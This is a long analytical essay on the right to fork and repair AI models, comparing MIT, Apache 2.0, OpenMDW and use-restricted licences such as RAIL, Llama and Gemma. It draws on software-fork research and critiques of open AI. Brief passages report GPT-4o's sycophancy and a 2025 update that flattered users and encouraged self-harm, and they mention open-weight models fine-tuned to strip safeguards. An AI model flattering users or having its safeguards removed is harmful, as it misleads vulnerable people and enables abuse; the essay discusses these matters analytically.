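Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. That access will end on 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's published schedule for developers. The company gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although its stated policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require less. Some customers may be able to keep a retired model for longer by buying dedicated capacity.

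Customers' fine-tuned versions will shut down with the base model. A business that fine-tuned GPT-4o to correct a fault will therefore lose the correction, and it can't move the corrected model to another host because it never had the weights. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

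Some users tried to build a replacement. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in February that they were setting up their own versions through the API and using GPT-4o to train them. A version that depends on the API will stop working when OpenAI turns it off. A different model trained on GPT-4o's answers may pick up its tone but will be an imitation.

Critics had called GPT-4o agreeable to the point of being almost sycophantic, and OpenAI gave its newer models more guardrails, partly to discourage the attachments some users had formed. Many of the protesters valued the warmth that worried the critics. If OpenAI had released the weights, users who liked the model could have kept it, and others could have trained it to flatter less. But OpenAI would have been unable to withdraw the model from people it was harming, which is a drawback of making users independent of the developer.

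### MIT and Apache 2.0 applied to weights

Users have this independence only if the licence allows them to change the weights and share the result. The MIT licence lets anyone who obtains a copy use, change, publish and sell it, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. Every recipient gets this permission directly from the original developer, so if the housing charity gives its repaired model to a second charity, the second one can use the original weights without asking the developer. The first charity doesn't have to share its changes or offer them on the same terms.

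Apache 2.0 includes an express patent licence, which a user loses by suing someone and claiming that the work infringes a patent. Anyone who passes on a changed version must mark the files they changed and keep the notices that credit earlier contributors. The marking helps with repairs because the next user can see that the weights have been changed.

Both licences were written for software and fit weights awkwardly. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, describes a file of weights as "a stream of data with a bunch of commas in it". He doubts that it contains anything copyrightable. If it doesn't, a licence based on copyright may leave recipients unsure what they have received. Other parts of a release involve other rights, such as the separate protection that European law gives some databases. Licensing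 each part separately is also a nuisance. In *For Approval*, Dolan (2026) recalls academic researchers who couldn't work out which licence applied to which part. The model developer Arcee AI found that Apache 2.0 covers code well but wasn't written for weights, configuration files and data released together.

The poor fit between software licences and model weights probably matters little to someone repairing a model. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, nobody needs a copyright licence to change them, and if it does, MIT and Apache 2.0 grant one. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that permissive terms are fairly easy to apply to models, and that he sees no compelling reason to choose a newer licence over Apache 2.0. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released its early models under custom terms that restricted their use but has since moved to MIT,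 which suggests that it also finds an older licence good enough.

### The terms of OpenMDW

The Linux Foundation released OpenMDW, short for "Open Model, Data and Weights", in 2025. It is a permissive licence for everything in a model release, and it grew out of the Model Openness Framework. The foundation worked with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others before releasing it.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 |
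|---|---|---|---|
| Material covered | Software and its documentation | The licensed work, in source or compiled form | Models, plus any data, documentation and software supplied with them |
| Patents | No express terms | Express licence | Express permission |
| Database rights and trade secrets | No express terms | No express terms | Express permission |
| Duties when passing on copies | Keep the licence and notices | Keep the licence and notices, and mark changed files | Keep the licence and notices |
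| Lawsuits that end a user's rights | None | Patent suits over the work, which end the patent licence | Patent or copyright suits over the materials, which end all rights |
| Model outputs | No express terms | No express terms | No restrictions |

OpenMDW applies to "Model Materials", meaning one or more models, including their architecture and weights, and all related data, documentation and software that the publisher provides under the agreement. A permissive licence covers only what the publisher chooses to release. A developer who uploads only the weights can fully comply with OpenMDW, MIT or Apache 2.0, and none of these licences entitles a user to the training data. The Linux Foundation's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* explains that a release under OpenMDW need not be complete.

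Recipients may "deal in" the materials without restriction, under any copyright, patent, database or trade secret rights in them. If the publisher includes a dataset, users may therefore correct it and publish the corrected version, as far as the publisher's own rights go. Other people may own texts in the dataset, and the licence makes each user responsible for investigating the materials and getting any permission needed from those owners. The usual disclaimer of warranties expressly covers defects that nobody could have discovered.

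Under OpenMDW, people who pass on a changed model need only keep the licence and the notices of origin. Unlike Apache 2.0, it doesn't require them to state that they changed anything, so someone who finds a fault in a copy may not know whether the original developer or a later one introduced it. The clause on outputs is more helpful, because it lets a repairer use one model's answers as training examples for another. Some commercial providers restrict what customers may do with a model's answers.

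### The copyright clause in version 1.1

Version 1.1 followed on 28 May 2026 with one substantive change. Under the first version, which SPDX's *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0* reproduces, users lost all their rights if they sued anyone claiming that the materials infringed a patent. The new version extends this to copyright claims. Both versions make an exception for people who sue in response to a similar suit against them.

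Suppose a novelist uses a model under version 1.1 and finds that it can reproduce chapters of her book. If she sues the model's publisher, claiming that the weights infringe her copyright, she loses her licence to use or repair the model, though other users keep theirs. She could still sue over a particular output and keep her licence, as long as she didn't claim that the model itself infringed.

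The Linux Foundation submitted version 1.1 to OSI for approval in August 2026, and the copyright clause dominated the discussion. Dolan argued that people shouldn't rely on a licence while telling a court that the licensed material is unlawful. Older licences applied this principle to patents because patent suits were the realistic threat to software. Model developers mostly fear copyright suits, because they build models from huge numbers of existing works. Nvidia, which publishes models as well as making AI chips, already had a similar clause in its licence, and the Foundation borrowed the idea.

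In *For Approval*, Schultz (2026) replied that few people own a patent but everyone owns copyright in what they write. If a model became indispensable at work, hardly anyone could enforce their copyright without giving up the model. Also in *For Approval*, Fleming (2026) pointed out that people can inspect ordinary software to check whether it copies their work, but can't do this with a model, and Simon (2026) thought that a licence that takes away freedom 0 over a copyright claim cannot assure software freedom.

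The objections are strongest when the publisher withholds the training data, because an author may then have to sue to find out whether the developer used her book. If Dolan is right that weights contain nothing copyrightable, losing the licence might harm her less than the critics fear, though the licence also covers other rights and users accept it as an agreement. The clause will never affect most people who want to fix a model.

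### Which models use OpenMDW

When version 1.1 came out, Nvidia announced that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in four of its model families. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026), an August post on the project's blog, counted the models whose weights were actually available under either version. It found 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers, and 30 of the groups were Nvidia's. It excluded copies and quantised versions made by other people, which would have inflated the total.

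Dolan's submission to OSI and the blog's count include these releases:

| Release | Publisher | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | Nvidia | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Trinity | Arcee AI | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | OpenMDW 1.1 |
| Seed-X | ByteDance | OpenMDW 1.0 |
| OpenSeek-Small | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | OpenMDW 1.0 |

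Models in the same family can have different licences. Arcee AI moved its earlier Trinity models to OpenMDW, but Nvidia's announcement did not change the terms of models it had already released. The licence named on a download page can also be wrong. The page for OpenSeek-Small has at times named a different licence from the one in the model's licence file, so anyone planning a fork should read the file.

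Only some downloadable models are still under permissive terms. TechTarget cites a May 2026 survey by Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk, who classified 40 models that weren't closed. He counted half as "open weights" and half as "weights available", a category whose licences may restrict use, and found none that qualified as Open Source AI.

### The American dispute over open weights

In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed an open letter warning Washington against over-restricting open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026) reported in *Open letters about AI development* that the letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, and interpreted it as an attempt to prevent a ban or limits on safety grounds. Google and OpenAI signed, although most of their models are closed. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, had not signed by 27 July, according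 to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

Much of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the published text of the letter, concerns American leadership, but it also recalls the open-source pioneers of the 1980s, who wanted developers around the world to be able to "study, modify, and improve software". As OSI pointed out in September, someone with only a model's weights has much less to study than those developers, who worked from source code.

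The signatories also argued that relying solely on closed models isn't inherently safe, because they too can fail or suffer breaches. When a closed model fails, its users have to wait for the provider to fix it, whereas users of an open-weight model can go back to an earlier copy or pay someone to work on the fault.

Mozilla reported in September that policymakers in Washington had debated a ban on publishing weights and decided against it. A ban would have affected people who repair models as well as the original developers, since anyone who shares a repaired model has to publish its weights.

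## The case for licences that restrict use

Under a permissive licence, people may use a model for anything, even a task its developers know it does badly. Some developers prefer a *use-restricted licence*, which forbids a list of uses but usually lets people change and share the weights. The best known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), first proposed in 2018. Large companies have also written such licences, often with extra terms that protect their own business.

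### Why developers want to forbid some uses

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues made the founding case for RAIL in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020). They argued that developers may have good reasons to control how others use a model, because they know its data and its weaknesses. One of their examples is a program that writes captions for photographs. It does badly in poor light, and it always produces a caption, even for an object that wasn't in its training data. Someone could still build it into an aid for blind people, who might be harmed by relying on a wrong caption. The developer can foresee this and could forbid that use in the licence. Similarly, the licence for a weather model trained only on data from the north-eastern United States could forbid forecasts for anywhere else.

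Governments could ban such uses, but legislators tend to lag behind the technology and write general rules, whereas each model has its own weaknesses. Companies can publish ethical guidelines sooner, but nobody can enforce them. A developer can attach a licence on the day of release and sue people who break it. Contractor and colleagues expected many organisations to comply without a lawsuit, because their lawyers already check the licences of the software they use.

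A developer who fears misuse can also keep the model private. OpenAI did this at first with GPT-2, an early language model, and published only a much smaller version. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with four developers who had chosen responsible AI licences. All four described a conflict between wanting to share their work and worrying about what people would do with it. RAIL therefore helps someone who wants to repair a model if the developer would otherwise have withheld the weights, but it only takes permissions away if the developer would otherwise have chosen MIT.

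### How the bans pass to later versions

BigScience (2022), the research collaboration behind the multilingual model BLOOM, wrote a general licence called OpenRAIL-M, and several other licences are based on it. The "M" stands for "model", and "Open" means that people may change, share and sell the model without paying. The licence grants copyright and patent rights much as Apache 2.0 does, but forbids 13 uses, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, harassing or impersonating people, giving medical advice, and publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it.

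Anyone who shares the model, changed or unchanged, must give recipients a copy of the licence and put the same bans into their own terms. Those recipients must do the same if they share it again. Offering the model as an online service counts as sharing, so a company can't avoid the duty by keeping the weights on its own servers. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes the licences, says that a company that fine-tunes a model into a commercial chatbot, for example, may sell the chatbot under its own licence, but that licence must contain the bans.

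The definition of a derivative covers any model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly, so a repairer can't avoid the bans by training a new model on the old one's answers. OpenMDW, by contrast, does not restrict outputs.

The RAIL Initiative compares this arrangement to copyleft, but the GPL passes on the right to change a program, along with its source. OpenRAIL-M requires only that the next licence include the bans, and it lets the next developer add other terms. The chatbot company may therefore withhold its weights and forbid customers to alter them. Its customers would have to follow BigScience's ethical rules but would be unable to fix a fault that the company had introduced.

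A ban can also outlast the defect that justified it. Suppose a hospital takes a model under OpenRAIL-M, fine-tunes it on blood-test reports, and finds in careful trials that it now interprets them reliably. The licence still forbids this use. The RAIL Initiative advises people in this position to contact the licensor, who can review the changes and, if satisfied, grant a separate licence. The original developer therefore decides whether the repair is good enough, whereas someone who forks ordinary software doesn't need that approval.

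Later drafters narrowed some of the bans. BigCode, a sister project that builds models for writing code, uses the *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, which is available in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of licence texts. It forbids medical advice only when someone intends it as a substitute for a professional's. It also requires anyone who shares a changed model to document the changes at least as well as the original developers documented the model. This requirement helps the next person who repairs the model more than anything in MIT or OpenMDW.

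A RAIL licence without the word "Open" in its name can rule out forking altogether. ccBitTorrent's *ccBT RAIL* (2025), made with the RAIL Initiative's online generator, contains a long list of ethical bans and also forbids users to make derivatives or give the work to anyone else.

### Commercial limits

Some use-restricted licences limit who may profit from a model. The AI Pubs RAIL licence, for example, permits only research. A university could repair a model under that licence, but a hospital could not then use the repaired model in routine care. OpenRAIL licences have no such limits.

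Meta's licences for its Llama models combine ethical and commercial terms. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* makes users follow a separate policy that, among other things, forbids fake reviews and requires them to tell people about an AI system's known dangers. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out must also ask Meta for a licence. That condition affects a few very large competitors but hardly anyone who wants to fix a model.

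The regional exclusion is more serious. Llama 4's models are *multimodal*, meaning they handle images as well as text. The use policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, grants no rights in these models to people who live in the European Union or companies based there, except as end users of products that contain the models. A firm in Lyon may therefore buy an invoice reader built on Llama 4, but if the model misreads French invoices, the firm has no licence to correct it. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, Meta attributed the exclusion to uncertainty about the EU's AI Act.

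Developers elsewhere must display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the names of their own models with "Llama". The Open Source Definition, by contrast, allows a licence to require a different name for a changed version. Meta's rule advertises the original model but makes it easier to blame Meta for a fault that somebody else added.

These terms still let most developers make useful repairs. Meta, for example, lets them fine-tune Llama for languages the model doesn't officially support, as long as they follow the licence and the use policy.

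### Developers who moved to permissive terms

Meta has since changed course, releasing a new model under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026 (Hugging Face, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026). *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) calls this an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes OpenUK's chief executive, Amanda Brock, who welcomed the absence of commercial restrictions but pointed out that Meta had released only the weights. The licence is therefore simpler for people who want to repair the model, but they have no additional materials to work with.

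DeepSeek had similarly moved to the MIT licence by the time of its R1 model. Ai2 first released Dolma, the dataset behind its early OLMo models, under its own use-restricted licence and later switched to an open data licence. Stability AI moved its image generator, Stable Diffusion, from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back again. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) interpret such changes as a sign that developers think about misuse but are unsure what to expect from clauses that no court has tested.

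The same researchers found that 12.1 per cent of the nearly 650,000 licensed models on Hugging Face in 2025 had RAIL licences, while 61.5 per cent had open-source licences. They describe RAIL adoption as increasing. The number of RAIL models had grown since their earlier count, but their share had fallen by about half, from 24 per cent in January 2024. Neither share shows how many developers chose RAIL freely. Many of the models in the 2024 count were image generators, a field in which Stable Diffusion was popular, and anyone who published a version of a RAIL model had to keep its bans.

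### Duties to update and remote restrictions

BigScience's first licence, written for BLOOM in May 2022, required users to "undertake reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model", which could have stopped them from staying on a version they had repaired. It also reserved the licensor's right to restrict uses that broke the licence, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. BigScience kept this wording in OpenRAIL-M that August, and CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for Stable Diffusion, repeated it four days later.

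The RAIL Initiative explains that the drafters had critical failures in mind and wanted users of a dangerous model to switch to a corrected version if its developers released one. This is a reasonable aim, but the clause applies to every new version, whatever the reason for it. Some users feared they would have to pay for each upgrade, even to a worse model.

A lawyer writing for the software company Sonar considered this clause in some ways the most radical in the licence, and asked what happens when a user adds a function that the developer's next version deliberately blocks. The licence has no rule for this. The housing charity that fine-tuned its model to recognise complaints about damp would face a milder form of the problem. When a new version came out, the charity would have to repeat its training and tests on it, or argue that doing so went beyond reasonable efforts.

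Later licences dropped the duty to update. OpenRAIL++-M, dated 24 November 2022 and reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* (2022), no longer mentions updates but keeps the licensor's right to restrict use remotely. BigCode's version does the same. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last changed in April 2026, cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, which has a separate licence. They allow Google to update the models but do not require users to install the updates. They also allow Google to restrict any use that it "reasonably believes" breaks the terms, whereas the OpenRAIL versions refer only to actual violations.

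Remote restriction has little effect on a model on somebody's own computer, because the licensor has no way to control a file of weights stored there. It matters more when people use the model through the licensor's own service. A licensor can also ask the site that hosts a fork to take it down, which the RAIL Initiative recommends if the publisher of a derivative has left out the use restrictions and won't add them. Existing users could keep using the fork, but others would find it harder to get the repair.

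### Six licences compared

| | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | OpenRAIL++-M | BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 | Gemma Terms | Llama 4 licence | ccBT RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for EU developers | No |
| Sharing changes | With the same bans | With the same bans | With equivalent bans and documentation | With the same bans | With the use policy and Llama name | No |
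| Commercial use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the largest companies need permission | Not forbidden, but copies are for internal purposes only |
| Forbidden uses | 13 | 11 | 14 | In a separate policy | In a separate policy | 24 |
| Termination | Patent suit ends patent rights | Patent suit ends patent rights | Patent suit ends all rights to the model | Any breach; user must delete derivatives too | Any breach; user must delete the model | Any breach; user must delete the work |
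| Duty to update | Reasonable efforts | None | None | None | None | None |
| Warranty | None | None | None | None | None | None |

The termination terms differ most in what a repairer could lose. BigScience describes its copyright licence as irrevocable, although the licence depends on compliance with its terms. Google may end the Gemma agreement over any breach, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and any derivative. Someone who had maintained a fork for a year could lose it over a missing notice if Google enforced the terms.

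All six developers also disclaim any warranty. The RAIL drafters so make users responsible for what they do with a faulty model, but forbid some of the uses for which a repair would be most valuable.

### Lawyers' complaints about vague terms

The lawyer writing for Sonar pointed out that criminal and product liability laws run to hundreds of pages, while RAIL covers the same subjects in about one. Rules this short are bound to forbid some harmless conduct and allow some harmful conduct. The BigScience licence, for example, forbids generating information for use in asylum processes. Its drafters were evidently thinking of officials who let a model predict who is lying, but the words also seem to cover a charity that translates refugees' statements. BigCode's later licence forbids only fully automated decisions in this field.

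BigScience also forbids any use that *has the effect* of discriminating against people with legally protected characteristics. An employer could break this rule without knowing it, because the training data had made the model biased. BigCode changed the rule to cover only intentional discrimination, which is fairer to the employer but gives them less reason to look for the bias.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, Kyle Mitchell, also a lawyer, asks who may enforce the bans. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass him. The licence requires the company to include the bans as an "enforceable provision", but it doesn't make clear whether Mitchell or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the company must. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence would let victims enforce the bans and make downstream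 developers report suspected violations.

Even a clearer licence would deter some people much more than others. Sonar's lawyer observed that hospitals, unlike serial harassers, have staff who read licences. The ban on medical advice might therefore make a hospital with a well-tested repair give up its plans, while the ban on harassment might stop hardly anyone.

The people who wrote the RAIL licences accept part of this criticism. In 2024 McDuff and colleagues compared seven licences, reduced their 77 clauses to 22 different restrictions, and concluded that the variety could confuse users. Someone who combines models under different RAIL licences will probably have to obey the stricter set of bans. The researchers responded by building a licence generator with standard wording. Each licence includes ten compulsory clauses, and developers choose among fifteen optional ones. People used it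 to create just over 300 licences in 14 months. With standard wording, a lawyer has to interpret each clause only once, though users must still check which clauses apply to a particular model.

In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues wrote that tools for tracking whether people obey the licences' bans on certain uses were "severely lacking". A scanner can detect RAIL-licensed code in a project but may not be able to detect how the project uses it. The researchers suggested public complaint forums and research into marking models and their outputs so that developers could trace them.

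### The Free Software Foundation's objection

The FSF rejects these licences on principle because a licence that forbids some uses denies people the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In April 2026 its licensing and compliance manager called RAIL nonfree and unethical in a post that Slashdot quotes at length. The manager also argued that RAIL doesn't require developers to release any of the materials the FSF wants users to have, so a developer can comply with every ethical clause and still have power over users. The ccBT licence supports this argument, since it forbids 24 uses and also bans all changes.

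But the complaint about missing materials also applies to weights under MIT or Apache 2.0. RAIL differs from those licences by forbidding certain uses. The FSF thinks such restrictions do harm by preventing people from using a program for the common good, and the charity that translates refugees' statements would be an example. The FSF would rather reduce injustice through more free software, strong copyleft licences, and organisations with the resources to enforce them.

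RAIL's supporters agree that its licences are not open source. The RAIL Initiative says so in capital letters, and McDuff and colleagues call the conflict with the four freedoms obvious. They present use restrictions as an option for developers who want them and don't argue that every licence should have them. In *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, BigCode answers people who ask why it should decide what others may do. It believes that a model's creators should do as much as they can to prevent harm while still releasing their work openly.

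That answer is more persuasive for malicious uses than for technical weaknesses. No repair would make it acceptable to exploit children with a model, so a permanent ban on doing so doesn't hinder honest repairers, even if it is hard to enforce. A caption program that fails in poor light is different, because somebody may fix it. Microsoft released its Phi models under an open-source licence and advised users to think carefully before using them where mistakes could be serious. Such a warning won't stop a reckless company, but a careful one can learn from it what to repair and is free to use the repaired model.

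## The case that the right to fork helps few people

People who argue for free training data, permissive licences or use restrictions mostly agree that the right to change a model is worth having. Some critics doubt that it does much for anyone except skilled developers and the companies that own the computers. It may also do nothing for people harmed by a copy someone else runs.

### Freedom for developers

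In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*, Kelkar (2026), who writes a newsletter on technology and society, argues that open source failed at its original political goal of freeing computer users and freed developers instead. Kelkar attributes this to changes in the world around open source, not to betrayal, and says that those now building open AI have not yet decided whom they want to free.

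In the early decades of computing, users and programmers were often the same people. When a research laboratory bought a machine, its staff wrote their own programs or adapted ones the manufacturer had supplied with source code. Bell Labs licensed its operating system UNIX to universities for between 150 and 800 dollars, and university staff could change it as long as the changes stayed inside the laboratory. Stallman, for example, both suffered from his printer's paper jams and knew how to program a remedy. An office worker with a faulty spreadsheet program today may have the same legal rights but usually can't use them.

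Even expert programmers seldom use these rights. Willison (2026), in *My comment on Devtools must be open source (exe.dev)*, observes that most of them can't justify the time it takes to read and change their tools' code, so they rely on other people. Like Maffulli, he thinks language models are changing this, and several times a day he asks a chatbot to fetch a program's source and explain how some part of it works. This helps less when the faulty program is itself a model, because a chatbot can't read weights the way it reads source code.

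### How often software forks survive

GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, calls every public copy of a project a fork. Most people make these copies to propose a change to the original or to bookmark it. Researchers use *hard fork* for a version that somebody develops separately. *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2020) found 15,306 hard forks among 47 million copies, or about one in 3,000. Among 2.9 million copies of GitHub's most popular projects, *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 3,820 with recent activity, endorsements from at least ten users and at least 100 changes of their own.

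Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, examined why people started 220 forks notable enough to appear in the English Wikipedia. In 60 cases the reason was technical, often a feature that the original developers refused to add. In 44 the original project had stopped or seemed about to, and in 29 the forkers wanted a project that listened more to its community. Many hard forks are unplanned. More than half of the 18 developers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed had first meant to contribute to the original project, and forked it after its maintainers ignored or rejected their work.

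Robles and González-Barahona recorded these outcomes:

| Outcome | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions continued | 95 | 43.6% |
| Only the fork continued | 65 | 29.8% |
| Only the original continued | 30 | 13.8% |
| Both stopped | 19 | 8.7% |
| The fork merged back into the original | 7 | 3.2% |
| Other | 2 | 0.9% |

These were well-known programs, so the figures probably overstate how well forks do. Zhou and colleagues covered obscure projects too. Of the 14,254 hard forks that split from an active project, 7,280 outlived it and 6,251 did not. In the other 723 cases, both were still alive. Another 1,052 forks tried to revive a dead project, and 632 of those stayed active for more than six months. A fork that somebody seriously maintains therefore has a reasonable chance of lasting, but most abandoned projects never get one. According to *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017),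 the median failed project had 400 copies on GitHub, yet developers rarely used one to continue the work.

Users also have to move to the fork. In *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem*, Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues studied packages of ready-made JavaScript code that developers build into their own programs. Over six years, maintainers abandoned 15 per cent of the 28,100 widely used packages. Even though their developers could program, only 18 per cent of the active projects that relied on an abandoned package ever removed it, by switching to a fork or otherwise. Those that did took 13.5 months on average. Developers reacted faster when the maintainer had posted a clear notice that the package was no longer maintained, so part of the problem was that they had not been told.

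Zhu and colleagues describe a flaw that could let an attacker run code on other people's computers. It affected a family of programs for unpacking archive files. The most widely used version, tokio-tar, was itself a fork that its maintainers had effectively abandoned. Another fork had the fix, but many developers still depended on tokio-tar without knowing that nobody maintained it.

### How users benefit from other people's repairs

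The best reply to Kelkar is that users don't need to repair anything themselves if a few skilled people do it for them. The Apache web server began as the successor to an abandoned program, and people who visited websites that ran on it benefited without needing to know that. The tenants in the earlier housing charity example benefit in the same way when a contractor trains the charity's model to recognise complaints about damp.

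Software fixes do spread between projects and their forks. Bug fixes made up 36 per cent of the 30,000 contributions from forks that Zhu and colleagues classified, and maintainers accepted about 90 per cent of all submissions from forks. The median time from a developer's first draft of a change, through the original project, to the last fork that adopted it was about three days. In a large family such as the variants of Linux, one fix can reach hundreds of projects.

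The right to fork can help even when nobody uses it. Zhou and colleagues point out that project leaders who know their contributors could leave have a reason to deal with complaints they might otherwise ignore. Sometimes a temporary fork is enough to settle a dispute. Developers unhappy with how Node.js was run started a fork called io.js, and the two projects merged once they had resolved their differences.

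But forks offer little of their work to anyone else. The median fork in Zhu and colleagues' study submitted about 7 per cent of its changes to the original project. Much of the rest was probably customisation that no one else wanted, though some of it was not. The researchers checked 153 cases in which one project had made a security fix that a related project seemed to need, and confirmed that the related project was still potentially vulnerable in 83 of them. Forks and originals usually have different maintainers with little or no contact, according to *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024). The makers of Marlin, which controls 3D printers, fixed one fault two years after a fork had fixed it.

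Kelkar is right that developers got the freedom, but users benefited from it more than his summary suggests. How much they benefited depended on whether developers shared their repairs, which no permissive licence requires.

### Dependence on computing power, data and distribution

In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made a different argument. They accepted that open releases have benefits, because people can inspect some of a system, reuse it and build on it. But they found that openness alone does not change the concentration of power in the industry, because a few large companies still control most of the resources needed to make and run AI on a large scale, including computing power and data. In their view, companies had also used talk of openness to influence regulation,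 and people had wrongly applied ideas about open software to AI.

A forked text editor can run on an old laptop, but a large model needs expensive graphics processors, and people who can manage them, for as long as anyone uses it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) explains that this leaves most users reliant on a few hosting companies, and that research funders have paid for training models much more often than for running them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, also considers the comparison with Linux weaker than it first seems, partly because development is so expensive that few companies can afford it.

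Ben Recht, a machine learning researcher whom Kelkar quotes, doubts that researchers without venture funding can regain control of their field, because minor advances on small models don't affect it. He welcomes open weights as a first step, but wants a research community with its own people, data and computing power.

Some of this has changed since 2024. Mozilla cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models are on average about four months behind closed ones. On one widely used index of model quality, closed models held the top four places in September 2026 and open models the next four. Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the leader, at 60 per cent of the price. A business that leaves a closed provider therefore gives up much less than it once did. The Swiss consortium that released its data and training code also trained its model on public supercomputers,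 so a country can now make a model without renting computers from a technology company.

Users are better off if they can change hosts without losing a repair, and this is the best answer to Widder and colleagues. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* argues that power is moving from the model to the software around it, which determines what an application can access, store and do. Small companies can write such software and repair it like any other program.

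The answer is weaker for someone who wants to maintain a fork for years. Mozilla observes that the gap between open and closed models resets with every release cycle. The leading open models keep up because well-funded laboratories train new ones, which a volunteer who has repaired last year's model can't do. The volunteer can move the repair to a new model only if a laboratory publishes one, and must then redo much of the work. Widder and colleagues' argument therefore still holds for training, though it has weakened somewhat for everyday use.

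### People harmed by copies that others run

Tech Policy Press gives the example of two developers who build on the same open model, one for a nurse-advice line and the other for a scam-call operation. Both have the freedom that the licence promises, but that freedom is of no use to the people who answer the scam calls.

A faulty model can harm someone even when its users intend no harm. Suppose a model produces the false claim that a schoolteacher was once convicted of theft. She may download the weights and train the claim out of her copy, but her neighbours will still read it in answers from theirs. Her right to change the model doesn't help her, since she never planned to use the model.

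With a closed model, one company can correct an error for everybody. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the previous version after people outside the company found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting companies can stop offering such a model, but people will keep using and sharing their copies.

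The right to change a model includes the right to undo someone else's repair. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. It is less clear how much open release adds to other harms. Bengio and colleagues consider AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited.

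Defenders of open weights can fairly answer that if a closed model's developer ignores the schoolteacher, nobody else can correct the model. With open weights, a university or a charity could publish a corrected version, and if the main hosting companies adopted it, most of her neighbours would stop seeing the accusation. Outsiders can also look for faults that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Casper and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with risks, credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time.

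Forking a model to fix it works for mistakes that nobody wants to keep, but it doesn't stop people who prefer the harmful version, and they are the whole problem for the children in abusive images. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers release models in stages, giving limited access before they publish the weights, so that they can find such dangers while they can still change their plans.

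### Disagreement over what counts as a defect

Casper and colleagues also mention thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They regard this as tampering, but many of the people who did it would probably call it a repair, because a model that refuses a reasonable request is defective to the person asking.

If a model won't discuss which doses of common medicines are dangerous, a nurse who needs the answer at work sees a fault, while the parents of a suicidal teenager may see the one feature they would insist on keeping. Both have good reasons, and testing can't show which of them is right. In politics, too, the permission that lets users remove a government's censorship from a model, as the free software movement hoped they would, also lets someone remove the model's refusal to write threats.

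The GNU Project accepts this consequence when it says that a free licence can't limit users to changes that others consider improvements. The RAIL drafters tried to avoid it by listing forbidden uses, which lets the original developer decide what counts as protection.

Forking works quite well when users disagree with each other, since the nurse's hospital and a school can each run the version they want, but it works badly when users disagree with everyone else. For example, a man who makes fake nude pictures of a colleague may be satisfied with his modified image generator. The colleague has every reason to call it defective, but she has no say in which version he runs.

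## Whether data and model licences bind later versions

The licence on a model's weights grants some of the rights a charity needs to share a repaired version lawfully, but the developer trained the model on texts and images that other people may own and license on their own terms. Wikipedia's contributors, for example, require anyone who shares an adaptation of their articles to use the same licence. If that condition applies to a model trained on Wikipedia, it also applies to every repaired version. Courts have only begun to consider whether such conditions apply to models, and most developers leave them out of their models' licences.

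### What data licences cover

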